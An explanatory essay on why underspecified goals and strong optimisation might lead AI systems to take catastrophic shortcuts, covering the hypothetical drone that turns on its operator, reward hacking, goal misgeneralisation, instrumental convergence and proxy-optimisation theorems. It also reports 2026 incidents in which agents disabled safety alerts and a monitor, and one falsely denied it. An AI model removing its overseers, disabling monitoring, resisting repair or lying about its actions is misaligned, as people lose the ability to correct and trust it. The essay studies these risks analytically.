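# Underspecified goals and strong optimisation: why an AI system might take catastrophic shortcuts or remove the people instructing it

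## The argument in five steps

People direct an AI system by giving it a goal, which may be a written instruction, a formula or a score to increase. The goal is underspecified when outcomes that those people would reject also satisfy it. One of the oldest arguments in AI safety is that a powerful enough system may reach such a goal by a shortcut, a way of scoring well that bypasses what people wanted. According to this argument, some shortcuts are catastrophic, meaning that they leave people far worse off than if the system had never acted. One possible shortcut is to remove the instructing party, the person or organisation that sets the goal and can correct the system or switch it off.

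### The drone story and its correction

A story that spread widely in 2023 illustrates the whole argument. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May of that year, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what he called a simulated test. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* (2023) reproduces the society's summary of the talk at length. A drone was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but at times the operator said no and it lost those points. So, in Hamilton's telling, the drone killed the operator. When the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, the drone began destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's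 orders.

Hamilton said that none of this happened. On 2 June the society added a note to its summary saying that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military (quoted in Tuquero, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, 2023). An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation (Air Force Times, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023). Full Fact could not trace who first thought up the story. It cautioned that outsiders cannot verify which simulations the Air Force has run, but it found no evidence for the original account (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

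The story is therefore not evidence of how any actual machine behaves. Hamilton still maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, and we can examine that claim on paper. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores 70, and a drone that destroys all ten scores 100. The scoring rule counts neither obedience nor the operator's life, so killing the operator loses no points and allows the drone to gain 30 more. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator would outweigh that gain, but attacking the communications tower would still carry no penalty.

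Killing the operator raises the drone's score only if silence counts as permission or the drone can get round the lock on its weapons, and the story never states either assumption. If the weapons stay locked until a "go" arrives, a dead operator can't send one, and the drone scores nothing from then on. The War Zone raised much the same doubt at the time. It asked whether someone had allowed the system to rewrite its own parameters, if it needed human input before any strike. It also asked why the trainers had only docked points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks outright, for instance by geofencing, which confines a machine's actions to set areas. For the operator to be killed, the machine's permissions and powers have to be wrong as well as its scoring rule.

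### Terms

The drone's points are an *objective*, which is a rule that ranks outcomes or gives each of them a number. A commuter who judges routes by travel time is using an objective. An *optimiser* is a process that selects actions or outcomes because they score highly on an objective. A satnav is an optimiser because it compares many routes and returns the quickest.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but they don't count it as an optimiser because it runs no search itself; its designer did the searching. Whether something is an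 optimiser in this sense depends on how it works internally, so good results alone are not enough to establish it.

*Optimisation strength* is how far an optimiser can move outcomes towards the top of its objective, compared with what would have happened anyway. A shopper who wants the cheapest kettle and can check every seller in the country has much more of it than one who looks in two shops, and will also find offers the other never sees, including stolen kettles.

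What people care about is often hard to measure, so they train or tell a system to maximise a measurable stand-in, called a *proxy objective*. For example, a call centre that wants satisfied customers might count calls closed per hour. *Reward hacking* is taking a shortcut to a high score or reward, in training or in a task with a grader, like a pupil who gets hold of the answer sheet before an exam.

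### The premises

With these terms the argument behind the drone story runs as follows.

1. The goals that people state leave out much of what matters to them.
2. Strong optimisation of a stated goal sacrifices what the goal leaves out.
3. Resources, power and continued operation help with most goals.
4. The instructing party can interrupt the pursuit of the goal, so ending that party's control can raise the score.
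5. A real system will be capable of acting on all this, and disposed to do so.

The first two premises are enough for a harmful shortcut, provided that some system finds and takes it, but not for a struggle over control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not acquire extra computing power to plan its deliveries or resist when engineers come to take it off the grid. Premises 3 and 4 are needed to explain why a system with such a fault would resist repair.

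Those two premises depend on the first. Resources and staying in operation are useful for almost any goal, including one that nobody would object to. But Carlsmith points out that a sound objective can itself distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of gaining power. If a company tells an agent to raise sales, and the agent's goal really does include preserving the company's ability to dismiss it, the company has less to fear from premise 4. The problem arises when the goal leaves that condition out.

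The first four premises are mostly about what would score well, and a person can work through them on paper, as with the drone's 70 and 100 points. Premise 5 is about machines that exist or will exist. It combines two claims, that the system would look for the shortcut and that it could carry it out, and either can be true without the other. A chess program would not find a bribe that would win the game, because it searches only moves on the board. Another system might find that option but lack the money to pay the bribe.

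According to Carlsmith, the capable system would have to outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It would also have to make and execute plans based on models of the world, and those models would have to represent fairly accurately what it would gain by having power over people. His own version of the argument has six premises and requires more than the one above, since it also covers the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of aligning them, and the step from local damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He put the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised this to more than 10%. He describes the figure as subjective and highly unstable, and it is best read as a measure of how much doubt can remain for someone who takes every step seriously.

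### Where the argument came from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had the first two premises by 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He asked people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his examples, people fail to intervene because the machine is too fast for them or because they notice too late. His bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles, but it does not try to stop the owner from intervening.

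The computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced premise 3. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same intermediate goals are useful for very different final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a superintelligent agent whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would in many situations have reason to gather unlimited resources and, if it could, to "eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". He added in a footnote that humans might be such threats. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide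 readership.

### Three places where a goal can sit

The word "goal" in the five premises can refer to three different things, and Hamilton's account of the drone switches between all three. The first is the training reward, which gave points for destroyed sites and took no account of the operator's veto. The second is the mission as someone would have briefed it, which was to destroy sites subject to a human's go or no-go. The third comes from the society's summary, in which the drone has a "higher mission" of killing missile sites and the no-go decisions obstruct it. This "higher mission" is a guess about what the training had produced inside the machine.

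The same three places exist in any system that people train and then use: the reward used in training, the instruction a user gives the finished system, and whatever aims the trained system has acquired, if any. Hubinger and colleagues use "base objective" for the criterion used in training and "mesa-objective" (after a Greek word for "below") for the objective that a trained optimiser actually uses in its search. Programmers choose the base objective, whereas the mesa-objective is whatever the training process happened to find that performed well.

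Their toy example shows how the two can differ without anyone noticing. An agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The reward is

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that has picked up a different objective,

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise,

earns exactly the same reward in every training maze. No amount of checking scores on those mazes tells the two agents apart. Put them in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, and the first goes to the door while the second goes, just as skilfully, to a red object.

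*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts how a game-playing agent was trained with a reward that it received if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which during training nearly always meant collecting the coin. It had acquired the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for such cases and distinguishes them from cases where the designers' specification is itself flawed. The paper stresses that the system pursues the wrong goal *competently*, which is why greater skill may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate of reward is biased, a better model of the world produces better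 plans for the wrong goal.

So an argument that holds for one of the three may not hold for another. The arithmetic about the drone shows that killing the operator maximises the reward, but not that a drone trained on that reward would do it. If the operator was never a possible target in training, the attack was never reinforced, and the drone may simply have learned to fire when it gets the go-ahead. Repairing the reward does not guarantee a safe drone either, as the coin example shows. Careful wording of an instruction also does little good if the system has not learned to follow instructions. If it has learned to ask before doing anything drastic, even a careless instruction may do no harm.

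Hubinger and colleagues give the underlying reason, which is that after training the system's behaviour depends on what training produced and no longer on the base objective. Much of the dispute about the argument stems from this distinction. Premises 1 and 2 are easiest to defend for rewards and instructions, because people write these down and others can check them for gaps. Premise 5, however, is about the trained system's aims. Someone who shows that a reward has many gaps, and concludes that the system will exploit them, still has to explain how the reward became the system's own aim.

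## What makes a goal underspecified

A goal is underspecified when some outcome satisfies it as stated but would be unacceptable to the instructing party if they could see that outcome in full. The definition assumes they see it in full because people sometimes approve a result only when they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. If the goal is to increase a score, it is underspecified when some outcome scores higher than another that the party prefers.

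By this definition, almost every goal that people give each other is underspecified. Someone asked to get some milk could satisfy the request by stealing it, and few people would think to rule that out. So calling a goal underspecified is not in itself a criticism. The danger depends on how bad the unwanted outcomes are, and on whether the system given the goal is likely to look for them and able to bring them about.

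### One instruction and its gaps

Suppose an electricity company tells an AI system to "reduce power cuts on this grid". The instruction doesn't mention prices, air quality or the safety of repair crews. A system could follow it by running old coal stations day and night as a reserve and sending crews up pylons in thunderstorms. The company cares about all three, but it left them out because the people it usually deals with take them for granted.

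The wording is also ambiguous, because "reducing power cuts" can mean fewer cuts, shorter cuts or fewer people affected. A system that only counts cuts would accept one ten-hour blackout to avoid fifty one-minute interruptions. It is also unclear whether planned disconnections for maintenance count. If they do, cancelling all maintenance brings an immediate improvement. A system that noticed such an ambiguity could settle it by asking the company one question. Things the goal leaves out are harder to fix, because nobody may know which question to ask.

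The company might try to remove the ambiguity by replacing the words with a measure, such as the average number of hours per year that a connected customer spends without power. Suppose 1,000 customers in a remote valley lose power for 20 hours a year and the other 99,000 lose it for one hour. The average is (20,000 + 99,000) / 100,000 = 1.19 hours. If the system permanently disconnects the valley, the average falls by 16% to 1 hour, but 1,000 customers have no electricity. The measure is precise, but it is only a proxy for what the company wanted.

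Instructions can also conflict. The same company may have ordered that no line ever carry more than its rated load. On the hottest afternoon of the year, the system then has to overload a line or cut off some streets, and the company has never said which order takes priority. S is empty, since no outcome satisfies both orders. The system will keep one order and break the other, and the company may reject its choice.

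Finally, "reduce" has no stopping point. The company would be content at some level and would rather spend the remaining money elsewhere, but the instruction does not specify that level. Bostrom doubts that setting a fixed target is enough to solve this. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in his 2014 book, gives his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it still gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by doing nothing. Similarly, a grid system with a target of 30 minutes a year could keep adding sensors and reserve plants to raise its confidence that it has met the target from 99.9% to 99.99%. This assumes that the system maximises the probability of success and that further effort uses up nothing it values. The summary notes that short time horizons, or goals that take few resources to fulfil,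 should make such long-term investments less attractive.

Even a goal that sounds mechanical, such as maximising paperclips, has gaps. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) asks whether staples would count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. He also asks whether an object is still a paperclip if nobody is left to clip paper with it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine that maximises paperclips becomes considerably less threatening. An ambiguous goal can therefore have both harmless and dangerous readings, and much depends on how the system chooses between them.

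### The outcome pump

The best-known thought experiment about such gaps comes from a 2007 essay by a long-standing writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the outcome pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user assigns each possible outcome a reset probability. When an outcome occurs, the pump either lets it stand or resets time and lets events run again. This makes the final probability of an outcome proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the pump lets it stand:

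P_pump(x) ∝ P(x) × (1 − r(x)),

where r(x) is the reset probability. With a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin lands tails 99 times out of 100.

In the story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it is almost certain to be reset, but a burning beam falls and kills the user before they can press it. If the user forbids explosions, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

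Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Each patch excludes one bad route and leaves the others open. The user wants the mother alive, but also unburned and preferably not traumatised. They would accept the family dog's death if it saved her, but would rather avoid it. A rule that covered every route would have to contain all these judgements.

The formula shows how much the disaster depends on the strength of the pump. Suppose that without the pump, a neighbour would carry the mother 20 metres from the centre in one case out of ten, and an explosion would throw her 200 metres in one case out of a million. If the pump's chance of keeping an outcome is proportional to distance, the rescue has weight 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the explosion has weight 0.000001 × 200 = 0.0002, so the rescue is still 10,000 times more likely. The two become equally likely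 if the chance of keeping an outcome rises with the fifth power of distance, and the explosion becomes more likely if it rises any more steeply. A careless goal that is fairly safe with a weak pump is therefore lethal with a strong enough one. Yudkowsky exempts genies that are not very powerful or intelligent from his warning.

The pump has no mind. It applies a function literally and can bring about any physically possible outcome that is not too improbable. The story is good evidence that the function missed most of what the user wanted, but weaker evidence that a rescuer needs a complete human morality. A firefighter who disagrees with the user about many things can still carry the mother out safely. The firefighter considers only a few ordinary plans and can ask if something is unclear.

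### Perverse instantiation and King Midas

Bostrom (2014) makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, but about an AI system rather than a device like Yudkowsky's. He considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must find a utility function for it, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. He uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which the AI does what people asked, but in an unforeseen and destructive way because that way is easiest. If the goal is to make people smile, for instance, the AI could paralyse their facial muscles. A commentary from IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes our surprise to natural biases and filters, which lead people who hear the goal to think of jokes and not of paralysis.

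Bostrom's example relies on more assumptions than the pump example. His machine chooses actions by how well they serve one final goal, it is powerful enough to act on everyone's face, and its goal has ended up being that people smile, regardless of why. A system that has many partial aims, or that settles for a good enough result, would not fit this description.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell often uses the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell also describes a machine told to restore carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, which does so by getting rid of the people who emit it. Both goals are clear, but each leaves out something so obvious that nobody thought to mention it. The results are catastrophic only if nobody can take the request back in time. In Ovid's version, the god removes the gift when Midas repents,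 and the damage stays small. The climate machine would need enough power over people to harm them, and enough speed or secrecy to act before anyone stopped it.

### Why people manage with incomplete instructions

People often give each other incomplete instructions, and disasters are rare. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain this with the economics and law of contracts. Nobody writes a complete contract, one that covers every situation, because people cannot foresee them all, drafting takes time and money, and some facts are impossible to describe clearly or prove to a court. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

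They see the same obstacles in designing rewards for AI systems, and conclude that a wrong reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Some gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may leave a question open because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later. Designers may likewise plan to revise a reward once they have seen its effects, but this works only if the system accepts the revision.

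Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it is put to work, a vase stands in its path. Its reward counts only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk round the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she breaks it, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation with other employers, and she may feel ashamed.

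Giving the robot a list of these customs would not be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case nobody would mind if the vase broke. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will need a system that can consult human norms as it works, since no designer can specify the right answers in advance.

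Employers can also cope by weakening the incentive. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend their time on test practice and neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed salary can give better results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest the same approach for a self-driving car. If designers can reward speed precisely but courtesy to other drivers only roughly, they may get better results by rewarding speed less strongly than they could.

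The mover can therefore work out from norms what her contract left unsaid, and norms also give her a reason to comply. A language model that has learned from a vast amount of text about manners, work and law has much of the same knowledge, but it may not have an equivalent reason to comply.

### Knowing and caring

An intelligent machine could know what people meant and still not do it. *Superintelligence 12* reports that Bostrom gives this answer to an objection to the genie stories. The objection is that a machine able to work out how to paralyse every face on Earth could also work out that nobody wanted this. Bostrom agrees that the machine would know, but its goal is to make people smile, and doing what the programmers meant is a different goal. His answer relies on what he called the orthogonality thesis in 2012, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together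 with more or less any final goal. Similarly, people know that the sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, and they still use contraception.

Critics respond that if the machine understands what people mean, its designers can give it the goal of making people smile *in the way people mean*. When Bostrom wrote his book, nobody knew how to do this. Petersen quotes Bostrom's explanation that programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so a programmer would have to define it in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. If goals had to be defined this way, a machine might come to understand happiness only after it was already very capable and pursuing a cruder goal.

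Language models acquire a usable grasp of "happiness" from text before anyone trains them to pursue a particular goal, so developers can draw on that understanding when they specify one. This removes one older reason for pessimism, that nobody could get such a concept into a computer at all. It does not refute Yudkowsky's argument as he describes it. In a May 2024 note, he denied having argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values, and wrote that his point was about how much has to go into what the machine *wants*.

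The remaining disagreement is about how a concept that a system understands becomes the one it pursues. The Future of Life Institute (2017), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, lists making AI learn our goals and making AI adopt them as separate problems. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* describes how a system could do the first without the second. Developers could reward a system whenever it makes people happy, and separately teach it what people mean by "happy". In unusual cases, the goal it learned from the rewards might still differ wildly from its explicit understanding of happiness. The argument is only that training could go wrong in this way, which leaves open how often it does.

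The comparison with genies also conflates language models with the formulas that compute rewards during training. The outcome pump is a poor picture of a language model, because the model interprets the instruction it receives. If an electricity company asks it to reduce power cuts, it can infer from what it has learned about electricity supply that the people in the valley should stay connected. A reward formula can't make this inference, so the outcome pump is a fair picture of it. The formula averages the meter readings, and disconnecting the valley improves the average.

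A model's habit of interpreting requests sensibly comes partly from training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the company trained GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or underspecified, and adds that such measures are imperfect. Such training also depends on somebody scoring the model's behaviour, and a flaw in the scoring can affect how the model treats every later instruction.

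Petersen questions the division between knowing and caring. He agrees with Bostrom that nobody can program a complex final goal in advance and that a machine would have to learn it. But he argues that learning a final goal means reasoning about it, much as a person who wants to be happy has to work out what happiness would consist of. The machine would have to make its goals cohere with each other and with its beliefs, and Petersen thinks this gives ethics a way to influence them. He concedes that coherence alone may not be enough, and cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. A system with a vague goal has to fill it in somehow, but coherence doesn't require it to do so the way its instructor would.

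In principle, asking a system what the user wanted and then watching what it does can help to separate misunderstanding from indifference. A system that misunderstood the instruction should answer wrongly, while one that understood but is indifferent should answer correctly and then do something else. Real cases are less clear, as two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 show.

A researcher had told an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model not to post messages on the workplace chat system. On 3 October the agent took the instruction to cover automatic safety alerts and switched them off. On 6 October an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying code, then falsely told the user it had not done so (Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* gives both dates).

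According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, the agent in the first incident initially decided that the "no messages" rule did not apply to alerts, then reversed itself. The wording seems ambiguous, since "messages" can include alerts, but the agent had already found the sensible reading. The researcher can hardly have wanted to silence alerts. Ambiguity explains the second incident less well, because a loosely worded request might lead an agent to remove a monitor but does not account for the false denial afterwards.

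OpenAI said that in both cases the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them" (quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*). According to CNA, OpenAI had not settled whether the models had followed their instructions too eagerly or were prone to escape oversight. The company acknowledged it had no satisfying explanation yet, and plans to look for one by building paired evaluations, rerunning the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examining the models' internal activity.

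## What strong optimisation does to whatever the goal leaves out

A gap in a goal can stay harmless for years if nothing pushes outcomes towards it. The argument's second premise is that strong optimisation does push them there, and sacrifices whatever the goal omits. Economics has a milder version of this claim. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives his wording alongside Marilyn Strathern's simpler version, which most people now know as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when it becomes the target. For instance, paying teachers by test scores can make the scores a poorer guide to what pupils have learned.

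Part of the explanation is statistical. Suppose an employer gives 100 applicants a test that is right on average but scores some people too high and others too low. The applicant with the top score is probably both good and lucky, so the score overstates their ability. If the employer tests 10,000 people, the top score will overstate ability by more, because the luckiest applicants will be luckier still. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even when the test is unbiased.

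*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* infers from Goodhart's law that greater capability makes a misaligned system more dangerous. The law alone does not support that conclusion, since the employer's top scorer is a little worse than you would expect from the score but still likely to be a good hire. In several papers, researchers have tried to work out mathematically when optimising a flawed goal gives a disappointing result and when it gives a disastrous one.

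### Taking resources from what the goal omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents the simplest model. A human cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so past a certain point a robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives the robot a proxy objective that counts some but not all of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as much as it can.

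Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Suppose one were still above that value. The robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the goal includes, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled. This happens even if the goal doesn't penalise the omitted attribute, as long as the resources that attribute uses could raise the score elsewhere.

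A floor may be tolerable, however, so this theorem does not show that the human loses anything. For any level of value u, however low, the second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually takes the human below u. The first is that the states which are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. The second is that the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever route the robot takes.

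Suppose an electricity company divides a budget of 12 between reliability (a), low prices (b) and the safety of its repair crews (c), and the true value of the result is

U = ln a + ln b + ln c, with a + b + c ≤ 12.

The company tells a system to maximise ln a + ln b and forgets to include the crews. The system starts at (1, 1, 4), with half the budget unspent. The last column of the table uses square roots instead of logarithms in the true value.

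| State (a, b, c) | Proxy, ln a + ln b | True value with logarithms | True value with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 4) | 0 | 1.39 | 4 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 2.77 | 4.16 | 6 |
| (5.99, 5.99, 0.02) | 3.58 | −0.33 | 5.04 |
| approaching (6, 6, 0) | 3.58 | falls without limit | 4.90 |

The system first spends the idle half of the budget on reliability and prices, which triples the true value. At (4, 4, 4) the company has the best outcome it could get, but the system can still raise the proxy, now only by taking money from the crews. The true value falls back to its starting level when c is down to about 0.11, and by then the proxy has reached more than 99% of its maximum. Nearly all of the harm comes from the last 1% of the score, so a weaker system that never reached it would have left the company better off than before.

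With logarithms, each halving of the crews' safety reduces total value by the same amount, so no gain elsewhere can compensate for losing safety completely. With square roots, safety can fall to zero and the total still ends at 4.90, above the initial 4, so the company is better off despite losing something it wanted. The first theorem holds in both cases, but the second condition for disaster fails with square roots because the floor at zero is not low enough. A catastrophe therefore requires the omitted attribute to be close to indispensable. Some things, such as breathable air, are, but most of what an instruction leaves out is not.

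Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, all of which compete for users' limited attention. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy because revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this proxy in the simulation, the true value rises, levels off and then drops. The same happens with any two of the four attributes in the proxy.

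Both theorems assume that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the human can keep gaining by revising it at intervals to include whichever attributes matter most at the time. The electricity company would notice the crews' safety slipping below 4 and add it to the goal. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, does not waste resources, and does not obstruct the revisions. If the robot can waste resources, it might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. A robot that held every omitted attribute constant would also be safe, but somebody would have to identify those attributes.

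### Goals that include everything and still go wrong

According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only "subset proxies", which drop at least one attribute entirely. A proxy could instead respond to everything people care about and still be simpler than their real values, and Neth thinks such proxies deserve study too.

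In the company's budget, suppose the proxy is ln a + ln b + w ln c, where the correct weight w is 1. With half the correct weight, the system chooses (4.8, 4.8, 2.4), for a true value of 4.01 against a possible 4.16. With a tenth of the correct weight, the true value is 2.93, still twice the company's starting value. The company ends up worse off than it started, at 0.76, only when the weight falls to about a hundredth of the correct one. So including the crews' safety in the proxy, even with a very rough weight, is enough to prevent the disaster, because the proxy now drops steeply as their safety approaches zero.

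This rescue assumes that the proxy has the right shape and only its weights are wrong. Cross and colleagues allow any proxy that rises with each attribute, however it trades one against another. They prove that if a bad outcome lies on the efficient frontier, the set of states in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse, then some such proxy leads to a bad outcome. The proof assumes that the attributes have upper and lower limits. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible, with no customer satisfaction, is on the frontier because any improvement in the food would mean fewer meals. A proxy can reward both attributes and still have its peak at that point.

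Elsewhere in the paper, the error in the agent's values lies in single states of the world. Researchers train an agent, compare its values with human ones, and deploy it if the two agree closely enough. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if the expected value for people falls to the lowest possible level as the agent's optimisation strength increases without limit. In their smallest example, an agent controls two sets of points on a railway as two trains approach a junction.

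| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, so it would pass any test that allowed disagreement on a quarter of them. The harm from the fourth state depends on how strongly the agent optimises. In one of the paper's formulas for an optimiser, each state's probability is proportional to e^(k × agent's value), where k is the optimisation strength. At k = 0 the agent has no influence and all four states are equally likely, so the trains crash 25% of the time. This rises to 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50.

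Cross and colleagues prove that, in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, any test tolerant enough to pass an agent that is wrong about one state would also pass some catastrophic agent. The number of states doubles with each set of points, so with 20 sets a test would have to guarantee that the agent was right about every one of about a million states. In a continuous world, no tolerance above zero is strict enough, because someone can always add to human values a spike at the worst state that is too thin for the test to detect.

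These proofs show that dangerous proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues are explicit that they do not show how likely training is to produce one. They call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would suit people well. For training to produce the spiked proxy, an agent that had learned to rank every safe arrangement correctly would also, for some reason, have to have learned to value collisions highly. Estimating how often this happens requires knowing which proxies training tends to produce. They suggest assuming a bias towards simple ones, but add that the resulting probability could be almost anything, depending on how one measures simplicity.

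A small error in a reward can matter when the agent can collect that reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Suppose the agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and then needs about 1,000 steps before it can reach it again. That averages 0.1 points a step. If the designers mistakenly attach 5 points to the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent earns the most by staying there forever and collecting 5 points a step. A sensible designer could easily make the mistake of rewarding progress towards a goal, and the problem can arise without an extremely high reward for some bizarre state.

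### Extreme scores and what lies behind them

The employer's test had errors in both directions, and picking the top scorer favoured the generous ones. Reward models, which developers use to train language models, have the same weakness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. The developers know that the reward model makes mistakes, so they usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Training maximises

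E[U] − β × D(π, π₀),

where U is the score, π is the trained model, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the trained model's answers, of log(π(x)/π₀(x)). It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model comes to favour answers that the original would hardly ever have given.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty is enough. The paper models the score as U = V + X, where V is the answer's real value and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which is how quickly large errors become rare. Height has a light tail, since nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people own thousands of times more than average. Formally, a distribution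 is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx).

When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score with almost no penalty by behaving exactly as before almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous undeserved score. Suppose that an error above t has probability 1/t³ in the starting model. If the trained model produces errors above 1,000 once in every 100 answers, they add at least 10 to its average score, and its divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in every 100,000 answers, they also add at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Larger and rarer errors can make the penalty as small as desired without reducing this gain. Now suppose that the errors have a light tail, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding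 t. Both strategies then give a divergence of about 10, so the model gains nothing by making its errors larger and rarer.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case in which the score rises without limit while the real value stays no higher than the starting model's. This outcome is much milder than "catastrophic" suggests, because the trained model need not be any worse than the one the developers began with.

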